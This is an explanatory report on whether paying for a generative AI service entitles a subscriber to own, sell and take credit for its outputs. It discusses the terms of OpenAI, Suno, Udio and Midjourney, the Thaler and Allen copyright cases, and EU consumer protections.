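# Does paying for an AI service make it acceptable to use what it produces? Rights, credit and disclosure

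## The argument from payment and the people it concerns

Many companies sell subscriptions to generative AI services, which turn a written request into text, images, sound or computer code. Subscribers often assume that they own the output and may use it and put their name to it. That assumption raises questions of contract law, copyright, the ethics of using other people's work and honesty in trade, and people who dispute it often dispute different parts of it.

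Suppose a woman pays for a month of an image service, types a description of a fox asleep in a fishing boat, picks the best of several results and orders fifty prints. She sells them for twenty dollars each at a weekend market. The illustrator at the next table complains that the company built its service on drawings like his. A customer who thought the print reproduced a watercolour wants a refund. The seller tells them both, "I paid for this."

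Her case is invented, but similar ones are easy to find. In May 2024 a young man, Ashok Reddy, posted that he had sold 60 to 70 per cent of his stock on his first day running a stall of AI-generated prints. Creative Bloq reported that many people questioned his right to sell them, since companies had trained many image generators on copyrighted material. Small Mart, a vendor market in Davis Square, near Boston, banned AI art after a vendor sold it there. Artists who sell at the market applauded the ban, according to Lucchesi (2026) in *Davis Square vendor market Small Mart bans AI art*. San Diego Comic-Con had allowed some AI art in its art show but reversed the policy when artists protested, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*.

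### How an output comes about

The picture of the fox is an output, meaning the text, image, sound or code a service returns to its user. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) describes the process behind an output as a supply chain. First, people make works such as books, drawings, photographs and software. Someone converts these into digital files, and someone, perhaps a different organisation, compiles the files into a training dataset. A developer uses the dataset to produce a model, often adjusts the model for a particular purpose, and builds it into a website or app that ordinary people can use. The user enters a prompt and receives an output only after all these steps.

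Training causes most of the argument. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* explains how it works. A model of this kind is a mathematical function with adjustable values, often billions of them, called weights. The weights start out random, so at first the model produces nothing useful. The developer's software runs an example through the model, measures how far the result is from the expected one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A text model is trained to predict what comes next, so after "Twinkle twinkle" it should give "little star" a high probability. To write a paragraph, the system selects a probable next piece of text, adds it to what is already there, and repeats the process. Many image generators are instead trained to remove random visual noise from pictures. They make a new picture by starting with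 noise and removing it in stages, guided by the prompt.

Developers want weights that capture general patterns rather than simply store the training examples. The later discussion of tracing covers how far they succeed. Ordinarily, the service runs the prompt through weights that training has already fixed, rather than fetching a fox from a stored collection. Some services also look up documents when they receive a request and feed them into the model along with the prompt.

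Four parties have a stake in what an AI service produces. The provider is the company that runs the service and sets its terms. The subscriber is a person who pays for the service as a consumer, without a business contract. A source creator is anyone whose work was in the training data. The audience is anyone who reads, hears, sees or buys what someone else made with AI.

In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) distinguish five groups. They add publishers and online platforms to the groups used here, and combine readers and users. Combining readers and users works well for a chatbot, where the person who asks the question usually also reads the answer. It works less well for the print seller, who is the provider's customer but also a supplier to everyone who stops at her table. This account therefore separates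 subscriber from audience. One person can also have more than one role. The illustrator at the next table may have a subscription himself, and Wührl and colleagues point to writers who use generated art, who may want payment for their own work while indirectly making free use of other people's.

Lee and colleagues remark that generation is the only part of the supply chain that most users see directly. It is also the part the subscriber pays for. She has a contract with the provider but not with the source creators, who may never learn that she exists. Her customers have never seen the terms she accepted.

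### Four things the money might have bought

When the seller says "I paid for this", she may mean that she has permission to use the picture, that she owns it, that she deserves credit as its author, or that nobody is entitled to blame her for selling it. A person can have any one of these four without the other three, but the everyday idea of an author encourages people to confuse them. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that the status of author has served to mark a work's origin, to assign praise and blame for it, and to ground rights in it.

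A person can have permission to use a picture without owning it or having composed it. The image service Midjourney, for example, lets its users rework pictures that others have posted publicly on it. Under Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), a user who only enlarges someone else's picture does not come to own it. She also did not compose it, and she remains responsible for what she generates.

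A firm may own the copyright in a portrait that its staff illustrator drew from a photograph of a stranger, but it cannot claim to have drawn the portrait. It may also need the stranger's consent before printing the face on mugs, and people will rightly blame it if it goes ahead without asking.

A novelist who has signed all her rights over to a publisher is still the author and still gets the credit. She no longer owns the book and cannot reissue it without the publisher's agreement, but she takes the criticism if it libels her neighbour.

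Freedom from blame differs from the others because a person can have it without any claim on the work. For example, a teacher might show her class a photograph that a respected archive has wrongly labelled as free to use. She doesn't have valid permission, and she neither owns the photograph nor made it, but few people would blame her.

Real disputes tend to mix the four. In 2022 Jason M. Allen entered *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture made with Midjourney, in the Colorado State Fair's contest for emerging digital artists and won the blue ribbon. *AI-Generated Art Won a Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* (Roose, 2022) quotes his reply to the artists who objected: "I won, and I didn't break any rules." This resembles "I paid for this", since both treat the approval of one body, the fair or the provider, as an answer to everyone. Many artists blamed Allen for the work the judges had credited to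 him. The U.S. Copyright Office refused him a copyright, and three years into his fight with the office he was preparing to sell oil-print reproductions anyway, according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*. He could sell prints without a copyright, but he wanted one so that he could stop other people from selling them too.

*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2024) offers some evidence on how ordinary people assign credit and ownership. It reports an art competition with 432 participants living in the United States. Some made images with an AI model, some judged them, some did both, and the ten best entries earned money. Participants could choose more than one holder for the rights to display and copy the images. More than 60 per cent chose the user, and about half chose the people whose work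 had trained the model. Only about a third would give the company that developed the model any commercial rights. Participants rated users and contributors of training data almost equally as authors, and rated the company lowest. Those who had made the images rated their own authorship lower than competing participants rated it.

These are the opinions of one online panel about hypothetical rights, and they cannot show who deserves what. But the participants had bought nothing. The researchers gave them the model to use and paid each of them $3.50, so a purchase cannot explain why they leaned towards the user.

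### The payment argument

Stated in full, the seller's reply is that nobody can fairly object to a user using an AI service's outputs, because the user paid for the service. This report calls that the payment argument. It needs four premises.

1. **Permission premise.** Payment bought the right the user is exercising, and that right still holds.
2. **Title premise.** The provider had that right to give, so it also holds against people outside the contract.
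3. **Source premise.** No wrong done to those whose works trained the model counts against the user.
4. **Honesty premise.** The use misleads nobody about who or what made the work.

Someone who accepts all four premises has little left to complain about in where the picture came from or how the seller presents it. Complaints about what a picture shows, such as a real person in a degrading scene, are separate, and hardly anyone thinks a subscription resolves those. An objector needs only one premise to be false. Different people dispute different premises, which is part of why arguments at the market stall don't get resolved.

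The provider is the natural critic of the permission premise. A plan may not include the use in question, or the terms may have changed since the user signed up. Midjourney, for instance, requires anyone working for a company with more than $1 million in yearly revenue to hold one of two named plans to own their images. A venue owner can also dispute the premise, because the provider cannot sell the right to trade at someone else's event. Paying for an image service would not have helped one vendor at Dragon Con, a fan convention, in September 2025. Convention staff told him that AI images were against the event's policy and that he had to close his booth, and they called security when he argued. Muddy Colors (2025) reported these details to correct headlines that the police had been called on an artist accused of selling AI art.

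People with a claim on the picture itself may dispute the premise that paying for the service gives the user title to it. A receipt for a bicycle settles matters with the shop, but it may not settle them with a woman who recognises the bicycle as hers. Similarly, a studio might say that the fox in the picture is its cartoon fox in a different hat. Another vendor might instead photograph the print, sell copies, and deny that the seller has any right to stop him. Midjourney tells users that they own their images "to the fullest extent possible under applicable law", which leaves open how much they own, and it gives no warranty of title.

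Source creators attack the source premise, and their complaint differs from the studio's, though the two are easily confused. The studio objects to a resemblance. The illustrator at the next table may concede that the fox looks like nothing he ever drew, but still object that the company used his drawings, without asking or paying, to build a machine that now competes with him. One could reply that training did not wrong him, or grant that it did and hold that only the provider is responsible. Whether training wrongs creators matters a great deal to both sides. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that some warn that requiring licences would stifle a transformative technology, because nobody could obtain them for so many works, while others fear that unlicensed training will erode the creative trades it draws on.

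The honesty premise concerns the audience, above all the customer who thought she was buying a reproduction of a watercolour. She would still have a complaint even if every source creator had gladly consented. Dishonesty can also undermine the permission premise, because Midjourney forbids users to intentionally mislead recipients about an image's nature or source. A seller who passes the fox off as hand-painted therefore wrongs the customer and also breaks the seller's own contract with Midjourney.

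Of the four premises, only the one about permission involves payment. Anyone who defends the argument must either support the other three separately or explain how payment supports them too. Payment does not support them by buying a guarantee. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the consumer terms of six AI services and found that all six disclaim assurances about the service's quality, whether or not the user pays, and make the user responsible for outputs.

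### Three answers to "where did this come from?"

Two of the premises concern origins, and people at the stall can misunderstand each other on this point even when they use the same words. If a customer asks where the fox came from, the seller can truthfully name the image service, but that only identifies the tool. A customer who wants to know whether anybody painted the fox needs either a frank seller or output provenance, which is a record of how a file was made and changed, including whether AI was used.

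The illustrator wants to know which training works shaped the picture and how much. Training-data attribution tries to estimate this. Wührl and colleagues explain that his question has two readings. He might be asking which existing works the output resembles, or which works influenced the model that produced it. A strong resemblance does not prove that the model relied on a work, and works that did influence the model may look unrelated to the output.

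A system may also look up documents while answering. If the seller asks a chatbot for a few lines about old fishing harbours to print on a card, the answer may come with a link to a museum's web page. The link identifies a document the system consulted, but it doesn't guarantee that the lines report the page correctly, and it doesn't identify any of the training texts that shaped the wording.

Answering one of these questions may not help with another. A file can carry a perfect record that AI made it without naming any artist. The seller could put a sign on her table naming the service she used and still be unable to tell the illustrator whether his drawings contributed to the fox. Wührl and colleagues think most users of text services would like to avoid plagiarism but currently have no way to be sure they have, because no one can reliably trace a passage to the training works behind it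 and commercial providers do not disclose what those works were.

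## What a subscription grants, and what happens when the terms change

The seller of fox prints relies first on the contract she accepted when she signed up, which contains any permission her money bought. The permission premise holds only if the terms cover what she is doing on the day she does it. A patient reader can usually check whether a use is covered, but it is harder to rely on the terms staying the same, because providers keep the power to change both their terms and their services.

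### OpenAI's clauses on output

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, govern ChatGPT, the company's assistant for text and images, for individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. As far as the law allows, the user keeps her rights in what she typed and owns the output. The words "as between you and OpenAI" limit this to disputes between those two. She could cite the clause if OpenAI claimed to own the picture of the fox and tried to stop her selling it, but not in a dispute with the illustrator at the next table, who never agreed to the terms.

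OpenAI then assigns to her "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. This transfers whatever rights OpenAI holds, but there may be no copyright in the picture to transfer, as the next section explains. The assignment resembles a quitclaim deed, in which a person gives up any interest she has in a house without promising that she has one.

The user also takes on responsibility for the output, including for making sure that it breaks no law. OpenAI gives no warranty that outputs are free of infringement, and the user accepts that she uses them at her sole risk. If she does have a claim against OpenAI, the company limits it, where the law permits, to $100 or what she paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is more. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, the price of twelve fox prints. (Some business customers also get an indemnity, a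 promise to bear the cost if someone else sues them. Ordinary subscribers do not.)

OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, and the rights it assigns to one user don't cover another user's output. Suppose a man at another market asks for a fox asleep in a boat and gets nearly the same picture. As far as OpenAI is concerned, each seller owns their own picture, but it hasn't promised either of them that the picture will be unique.

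A user may not present output as human work when it is not, or use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a separate document updated on 13 November, contains more exceptions and prevails over the main terms where the two conflict. ChatGPT's spoken replies are for non-commercial use only, and the assignment excludes them. A subscriber who asks for a bedtime story may therefore sell the text but not a recording of ChatGPT reading it aloud. Material that ChatGPT fetches from a connected app belongs to neither the user nor OpenAI, and third-party licences may apply to code that ChatGPT writes.

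Neither document forbids selling ordinary text or pictures. The permission premise therefore looks sound for a seller who used ChatGPT, at least as far as OpenAI is concerned, but her payment has little to do with it. The ownership clause doesn't distinguish between free and paid accounts, so someone who has never paid OpenAI has the same permission to sell what he makes.

### When the right comes with the plan

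At Suno, a service that makes complete songs from written requests, payment affects what a user may do. Suno had more than 2 million paid subscribers as of February 2026, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). People on the free plan may use their songs only for personal, non-commercial purposes. The terms that applied until September 2026, as quoted by the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, also required them to credit Suno.

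In the spring of 2026, songs made during a paid Suno subscription came with commercial rights, according to *Rights & Ownership*, an index of Suno's help articles. Subscribing later did not by default extend those rights to earlier songs. Someone who made one song on the free plan on Monday and another after subscribing on Tuesday could sell only the second, even if nobody could tell them apart. Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership* reports that Suno might grant rights in an older song in limited cases but did not guarantee it, and that Suno took no share of what subscribers earned.

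A Suno subscriber who says "I paid for this" is therefore giving a relevant answer, at least to Suno, but it may be incomplete. According to Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a legal guide current to late November 2026, songs made with Suno's remix features are limited to non-commercial use even on paid plans.

### Six services compared

Pandit and colleagues read the terms that an EU consumer would see for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT, using copies archived on 6 November 2025. The terms ran to 21 documents, seven of them for ChatGPT alone. Four annotators worked in pairs through 59 questions, such as who holds rights in outputs and who is liable for them. Although they were reading closely, they missed things and disagreed. In 57 cases only one of a pair reported an answer, and in 29 the two reported different answers. A colleague with experience of legal terms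 then settled each case with them.

All six providers granted users rights in outputs, while disclaiming quality and putting liability on users. All promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms, but reserved the power to change the service itself without notice. Every provider except DeepSeek prohibited users from training models on outputs, though OpenAI's present ban covers only competing models. A hobbyist training a small model on her own fox pictures, for her own use, may well be within OpenAI's rules.

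Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms favour the provider. The provider alone controls the model, the filters and the hidden instructions added to each request, while the user can only reword her prompt. Yet if an output infringes someone's copyright, the terms hold the user responsible, whatever data the provider trained on. Five of the six providers also expressly reserved the right to train on customers' inputs and outputs unless the customer opted out. Google was the exception in the documents the researchers analysed, though earlier work found similar wording in its privacy policy. Pandit and colleagues argue that companies can't defend this as something users give in exchange for a free service, because the same rule applies to people who pay. They also object that providers hold the user solely responsible for outputs and then restrict what she may do with them, even where her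 use would do the provider no economic harm.

Providers have reasons for their terms too. They cannot know what a customer will do with a picture. A man who asks for a famous cartoon character and prints the result on mugs has made both choices himself. No company can honestly guarantee that a system working by probabilities will always be accurate, or that nobody else will get a similar picture. A cheap plan sold to millions of people also brings in little money to insure each of them. The training ban protects an expensive product from copying and does not affect a person who sells prints. In Europe, the terms are also less one-sided than a list of disclaimers suggests. In OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which have the same ownership clause, the company promises to provide the service with reasonable skill and care, acknowledges the consumer's legal guarantee, and accepts that she can sue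 in her local courts.

These answers are good when the user caused the problem, but much weaker when she made an innocent request and unknowingly received a close copy of a drawing from the training data. She has no way to check for this, and the provider is far better placed to do so, so the charge of imbalance seems right here. The complaint about missing quality assurances is less specific to AI, and Pandit and colleagues themselves think it highly likely that such disclaimers are widespread in other services. They mostly call the clauses "potentially" unfair and ask consumer authorities to investigate.

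### Udio turns off downloads

A service can also change after people have subscribed. The major record companies sued Udio, another service that generates songs, in June 2024 over its training. In late October 2025, Udio settled with one of them, Universal Music Group, and disabled downloads, so subscribers could no longer get their own songs off the site. After they protested, Udio reopened downloads for 48 hours and offered extra credits, the units that users spend on generating more music.

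Dynamoi's *Do I Own AI Music?*, a guide on a company blog, reports that Udio tells users they can do what they want with the content they generate. But a musician who can only play her song on Udio's website cannot send it to a distributor. She still has permission to distribute it but no longer has the means.

The 48-hour window helped people who heard about it in time and had few songs to save, but not a subscriber who spent those two days in hospital. The credits were an odd remedy, since people were upset that they couldn't take songs off the site, and the credits paid for making more songs there.

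### Suno's changing account of ownership

Suno's subscribers saw both the wording of their rights and their access to files change. In March 2025, Suno's help article *Who owns an extension?* said that paying subscribers owned the songs they generated, provided they followed the company's terms. Suno kept ownership of songs made on the free plan.

On 25 November 2025 Suno settled with Warner Music Group, one of the record companies suing it, and the two entered a licensing partnership. Suno then rewrote its help pages. By December, according to Dynamoi, it was telling subscribers that they had commercial rights but were generally not considered the owners of their songs. But Dynamoi's *Can You Sell Suno Music?* found that a help page updated on 7 January 2026 again told subscribers that they "own the songs". Suno's *Who owns my songs after I cancel my subscription?*, also online that January,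 said that people who cancelled remained the owners and kept their commercial licence, and advised them to keep their invoices as proof of ownership.

Articles about Suno contradict one another partly because they describe its terms in different months. The current terms took effect on 3 September 2026, and ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms, captured them the following day in *Suno terms of service*. Under them, Suno assigns to Pro and Premier subscribers its rights in "any Output owned by Suno" that came from their submissions. Much like OpenAI's "if any", this wording transfers whatever rights Suno has without promising that it has any, so both of Suno's earlier descriptions were partly true. Terms.Law adds that Suno gives no warranty that copyright will exist in a song, and that the assignment clause does not name Platinum, the $120-a-month plan that Suno advertises with commercial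 rights.

The more important change limited downloads. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 10 August, announced that from 3 September Pro subscribers could download 20 songs a month and Premier subscribers 60, with more available for purchase. Free users got seven trial downloads in total, for personal use only. The limits also applied to songs people had already made. Suno said it wanted to make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music", and it exempted Premier subscribers working in Suno Studio, its production software.

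These numbers are small compared with how many songs subscribers can make. In June 2026 Suno's sales page, *Start making music for free*, offered Pro subscribers enough credits for up to 500 songs a month and Premier subscribers enough for up to 2,000. A Pro subscriber can now download 4 per cent of that maximum each month. If she had left 500 songs on the site, downloading them all without paying extra would take 25 months, during which she could not download anything new.

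The change also added a step before a subscriber gets commercial rights to a song. In June, she only had to make the song while subscribed. Since September, she has also had to download it as a paying subscriber. Terms.Law reads the current terms to mean that nobody may use an undownloaded song commercially, and that recording a song as it plays does not count as downloading it.

This is hard on anyone who trusted the January help page. Suppose a woman made forty songs on a paid plan, read that she would keep her commercial licence after cancelling, and cancelled in February without downloading them. She can still play the songs in her library, but Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* puts former subscribers on the free plan's download limits, and downloads on that plan carry no commercial rights. To sell the songs, she would have to subscribe again and download them, or argue that the old promise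 still binds Suno.

Suno handled the change better than Udio in several ways. It gave subscribers 24 days' notice, during which they could save their work. Songs stay playable on every plan. According to Terms.Law, the commercial rights in a permitted download are perpetual and survive cancellation and later changes to the limits. Suno did less for annual subscribers. In its FAQ, it tells people who paid for a year with unlimited downloads only that they can cancel. A Premier subscriber who paid for a year in June spent $288 in advance, and under Suno's terms payments are non-refundable unless Suno decides otherwise.

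### What a subscriber could fairly expect

Subscribers can't reasonably expect a service never to change. Suno, for example, has retired its older models, so a subscriber who liked how they sounded can no longer make new songs with them. She may be disappointed, but a monthly fee buys a month of service, and she can leave. Companies also have to settle lawsuits, and a settlement with a record label may be necessary to keep the service open.

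Work that she has already made is different. She chose the plan and spent credits, and perhaps hours of her evenings, on the understanding that she could keep and sell the result. If the company changes this afterwards, it changes what she got for money it has already received. Although she accepted terms allowing changes, few people who accept such a clause take it to mean that the company may restrict the use of songs they made last year, particularly when it told them on its help pages that the songs were theirs.

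A fair rule would let providers change the service for the future, as long as they give people enough time to collect what they have made and do not change the rights in that work. OpenAI's European terms come close to this, since changes apply only "going forward". Udio fell well short of this standard. Suno met it for attentive subscribers in August 2026, but not for those who had already left, trusting its assurances. A subscriber could not fairly expect endless free storage, or a promise that no one else would get a similar song, because no provider offered either.

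### European law on unfair terms and changed services

EU law turns some of these expectations into rights. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 applies to standard terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate, and any that are unfair do not bind the consumer. As Pandit and colleagues explain, a term is unfair if it is contrary to good faith and causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including one that lets a supplier unilaterally alter the characteristics of a service "without a valid reason".

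Udio would presumably have relied on a general power to change its service. A court would look at how broad that power was and whether the contract gave reasons for using it. If Udio could remove any feature at any time for any reason, the clause would be hard to defend, because it would let the company keep a subscriber's money while withdrawing much of what she paid for. Udio could answer that settling a lawsuit is as valid a reason as a company can have. Pandit and colleagues would judge a reason by whether the change benefits consumers and whether the company tells them about it. Udio's subscribers benefited if the settlement saved the service, but it is hard to see how losing their files helped them.

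A second law, Directive 2019/770 on digital content and digital services, deals directly with changes of this kind. A company that supplies a digital service over a period may alter it, beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed, on these conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The change brings the consumer no additional cost.
- The company informs the consumer clearly.
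- If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the company tells her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She may then end the contract free of charge within 30 days.

Losing all downloads is not minor for someone who makes songs to release them. Udio opened its 48-hour window only after it had shut downloads off, so the window could not serve as advance notice. Udio therefore seems to have failed the last condition, even if its reason was valid. A subscriber in the EU could have ended her contract and recovered her fee for the remaining period. The extra credits would not have removed that right, because the exception applies only if the company lets the consumer keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

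She might also have had a claim to the songs themselves. A consumer who ends a contract under this directive can ask for content she "provided or created" while using the service, and the company must let her retrieve it free of charge, within a reasonable time and in a common format. Udio could object that its model created the songs and she only asked for them, though that objection wouldn't apply to her own lyrics and recordings. A court would have to decide whether writing a prompt counts as creating the song under this rule. It could say yes without making her an author in copyright law, because the rule is meant to stop companies from keeping customers' material from them when they leave.

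Suno's change would be easier to defend under the same rules because Suno gave notice. It is harder to defend for annual subscribers, who paid for unlimited downloads and must now buy extra ones to use the service as before. That looks like an additional cost. If they end the contract, they are entitled to a refund for the unused months, regardless of Suno's refund terms.

Both directives protect only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, and they apply to a foreign company only if it directs its service at consumers in the EU. A hobbyist making an album for her family would qualify, but a composer who uses Udio for client work probably would not. The print seller falls somewhere between them. OpenAI's European terms include an addendum for commercial use, which sets the same $100 or twelve-month cap as in America and applies California law instead of her own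 country's. She may lose some of the protection she had when she made pictures for fun if she sells them.

### What a subscriber in the United States can do

The United States has no general federal law like the EU's rules on changed digital services. A subscriber there has to argue that the company broke its contract, or that it violated state consumer law by misleading her when it sold her the plan. A saved copy of an old sales page or help article would be useful evidence for either argument. She would also want her invoices, as Suno advised.

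Her contract usually determines where she can take the complaint. OpenAI requires its American users to go to arbitration, a private hearing before someone who is not a sitting judge, and to bring claims individually, not as a class. A user can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. She can also take an individual claim to a small claims court, which is probably the better route for a sum of this size. ConductAtlas' machine-written summary of Suno's terms describes a similar arrangement, with individual arbitration and no class actions. According to the summary, people who did not want the September terms had 30 days to close their accounts.

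A subscriber could recover little in any case, because Suno limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the last six months or $100, whichever is more. A Premier subscriber who paid $288 for a year in June could claim up to that amount in September. If she had paid in January instead, her limit would be $100, because she would have paid nothing in the last six months. A lawyer would be unlikely to take the case for that amount, and the ban on class actions stops her from sharing the cost with other subscribers who had the same loss.

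## What copyright law says about owning an output and being sued over it

The terms a subscriber accepts bind only her and the provider, but the title premise concerns everyone else. It can fail in two ways. Another vendor may photograph the fox print and sell copies, and the woman who generated it may have no right to stop him. Or an illustrator may recognise his own fox in hers and sue her. She could lose both disputes over the same picture, because a picture with no copyright of its own can still infringe somebody else's.

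### What a provider has to give

OpenAI assigns the subscriber its rights in an output, "if any". Because nobody can transfer a right they do not have, the subscriber receives only the rights OpenAI had, which may be none.

Under American law, a copyright belongs first to the author, or to the author's employer if making the work was part of the job. Nobody at OpenAI decided that the fox should be asleep, so if the picture has an author, it is most likely the woman who asked for it. She would then own the copyright without needing OpenAI to assign it to her. If she isn't the author, the picture probably has none, and OpenAI has no copyright to assign. Either way, the assignment gives her very little to use against the man with the camera.

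### Thaler and the human author

In November 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as its author and said it had made the picture on its own. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, he wanted the Copyright Office to treat the picture as a work made for hire, the category under which an employer owns what its staff create. The Office refused in August 2019, and a federal judge upheld the refusal in August 2023.

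The appeal court in Washington agreed in March 2025. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the court's opinion, Millett (2025) concluded that a machine cannot be an author under the Copyright Act of 1976, because a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". Thaler had warned that this rule would leave everything made with AI unprotected. Millett answered that the author can be the person who "created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

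On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal. The appeal court's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still consider human authorship in a later case.

Thaler had claimed no creative part in the picture, so the judges did not have to decide how much a person must contribute to hold copyright. His case therefore does not settle whether a subscriber who rejects forty generated pictures of a fox and keeps the forty-first has contributed enough.

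In early 2023, the Copyright Office had already considered a more typical mix of human and AI work. Kristina Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and illustrated it with Midjourney. *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Office accepted copyright in the text and the arrangement of the material but refused it for the generated images.

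### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Allen, who won the Colorado State Fair prize, made the best-known claim that prompting can be authorship. He told the Office that he had entered revisions and prompts "at least 624 times", according to Reed Smith's *How to navigate the distinction between AI-generated material and AI-assistive use*. He then edited his chosen image in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) summarises his court filings, in which he says the whole effort took more than 100 hours. The Office offered to register his own contributions if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. He refused and sued in September 2024.

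Allen compares himself with a photographer. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld a copyright in a posed photograph of Oscar Wilde, rejecting a printing company's argument that photographs are merely the product of a machine. Photographers still get a copyright when the camera gives an unexpected result or chance plays a part. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports Allen's argument that the Office therefore requires AI users to have a precise control it has never required of anyone else.

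In January 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office argued in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Allen gave Midjourney ideas, which copyright does not protect, and that the system produced the visible expression, which copyright would have protected if a person had made it. The Office cited Midjourney's documentation and Allen's own account as evidence that his prompts could not control the details. It also argued that choosing a favourite from the results did not make Allen the author of the picture, because nobody becomes an author by adopting a work, and that the amount of work he put in was irrelevant.

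The Office is right that Allen's labour doesn't in itself earn him copyright. American law requires originality, so his 624 prompts matter only as evidence that he shaped what the picture looks like. They could be good evidence. If he asked for specific changes, such as warmer light or figures closer to the window, and kept correcting until the picture matched the one in his head, he controlled a good deal of it. But if he repeatedly asked for something more dramatic and kept the best result, he was mostly choosing among results. It is hard to know which he did, because he declined to show the Office his prompts, saying they were confidential.

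His comparison with photography is more convincing about chance than about control. A street photographer who catches a pigeon by luck still chose where to stand and when to press the shutter, and those choices determine much of what appears in the frame. The Office's position is less clear-cut than its lawyers suggest. Its January 2025 report concluded that prompts alone are not enough for copyright, but accepted that people can own creative selections and changes that are visible in an output. It also promised to judge each case on its facts. IP & Media Law Updates describes critics who think that in practice the Office refuses registration whenever AI produced the expressive parts, whatever the person did.

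Allen was still waiting for a decision on 7 July 2026, when Romano Law wrote about the case. Copyhype (2026), a copyright blog, lists no ruling in the weekly news round-ups it published between 30 October and 20 November. Even if Allen wins, he might not get his copyright, because he is challenging the Office's decision under administrative law and the judge may just tell the Office to look at the facts again.

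### What different users can protect

The seller who typed one sentence and picked the best of several fox pictures almost certainly has no copyright in it in the United States, so another vendor may photograph her print and sell copies. She owns her fifty sheets of paper, and she may own a copyright in the wording of her prompt if it was long and inventive, but neither lets her stop him.

If she had spent a month on the fox and used several hundred prompts, she would be in Allen's position. The Copyright Office would refuse to register the generated picture, though a Colorado judge might eventually order it to reconsider. She would be unwise to build a business on that possibility.

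Editing gives her a firmer claim, but it covers less of the picture. If she paints a harbour behind the fox by hand, she owns the copyright in the harbour. A rival who copies the whole print infringes it, but he may cut out the fox and use that. Brightening the picture or trimming its edges would not give her any copyright. If she registers the print, she has to disclaim the generated fox. The Office told the court that Allen could probably have registered his picture on these terms, and that it has granted thousands of registrations for works made with AI.

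In a newer case, Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and used AI software to render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. He sued in May 2026 after the Office refused to register the result. IP & Media Law Updates suggests his facts may be stronger than Allen's, since his photograph is still visible in the final image and it is unclear what he would have to disclaim. A subscriber who uploads her own drawing of a fox and asks for it in watercolour has the same advantage.

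An author who writes a children's story and generates its pictures with AI is in the same position as Kashtanova. She owns the copyright in the story and, if she arranged the words and pictures creatively, in the arrangement, but not in the individual pictures. Reprinting the book without her permission would infringe her copyright, but printing one of the generated pictures on a mug would not.

A lot of money can depend on these distinctions. Copyhype reports that in November 2025 two games companies sued Memetum Lab in California. Memetum Lab is an agency for the creators of the "Italian Brainrot" characters, which are internet jokes made with generative AI. The companies had used characters such as Tim Cheese in a video game, *Steal a Brainrot*, and they want the court to rule on the copyright that the agency allegedly holds in the characters.

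### China, the United Kingdom and India

Courts apply the copyright law of the country where someone seeks protection, so an image of a fox that anyone may copy in Boston may be protected in Beijing. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man named Li, who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman. A blogger had used the picture to illustrate a poem without asking him. The court held that Li had expressed his own aesthetic judgement by choosing the prompts, setting the parameters and adjusting the results, and it awarded him 500 yuan, about $70.

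Allen might well have won before that court, but he would probably have had to show his prompts. In 2025 the same court rejected a claim from someone who could not produce records of how a picture was made, and a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair. China's highest court issued a revised interpretation for copyright cases in August 2026. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (2026) lists subjects it covers, such as damages and artworks in public places, but does not list AI.

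Under the United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is the person who made the necessary arrangements for its creation, and the copyright lasts fifty years. Parliament did not say whether that person is the one who typed the request or the company that built the system. In a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court held that the programmer, not the player, was the author of the images on screen, because it did not regard the player's input as artistic. If a court treated an AI company the same way, the company would own a copyright that the assignment clause in its terms could transfer to the user.

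A British subscriber still should not rely on this provision. The work must be original, which courts usually take to mean its author's own intellectual creation, and a picture with no human author seems unlikely to meet that test. In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation that included removing the provision.

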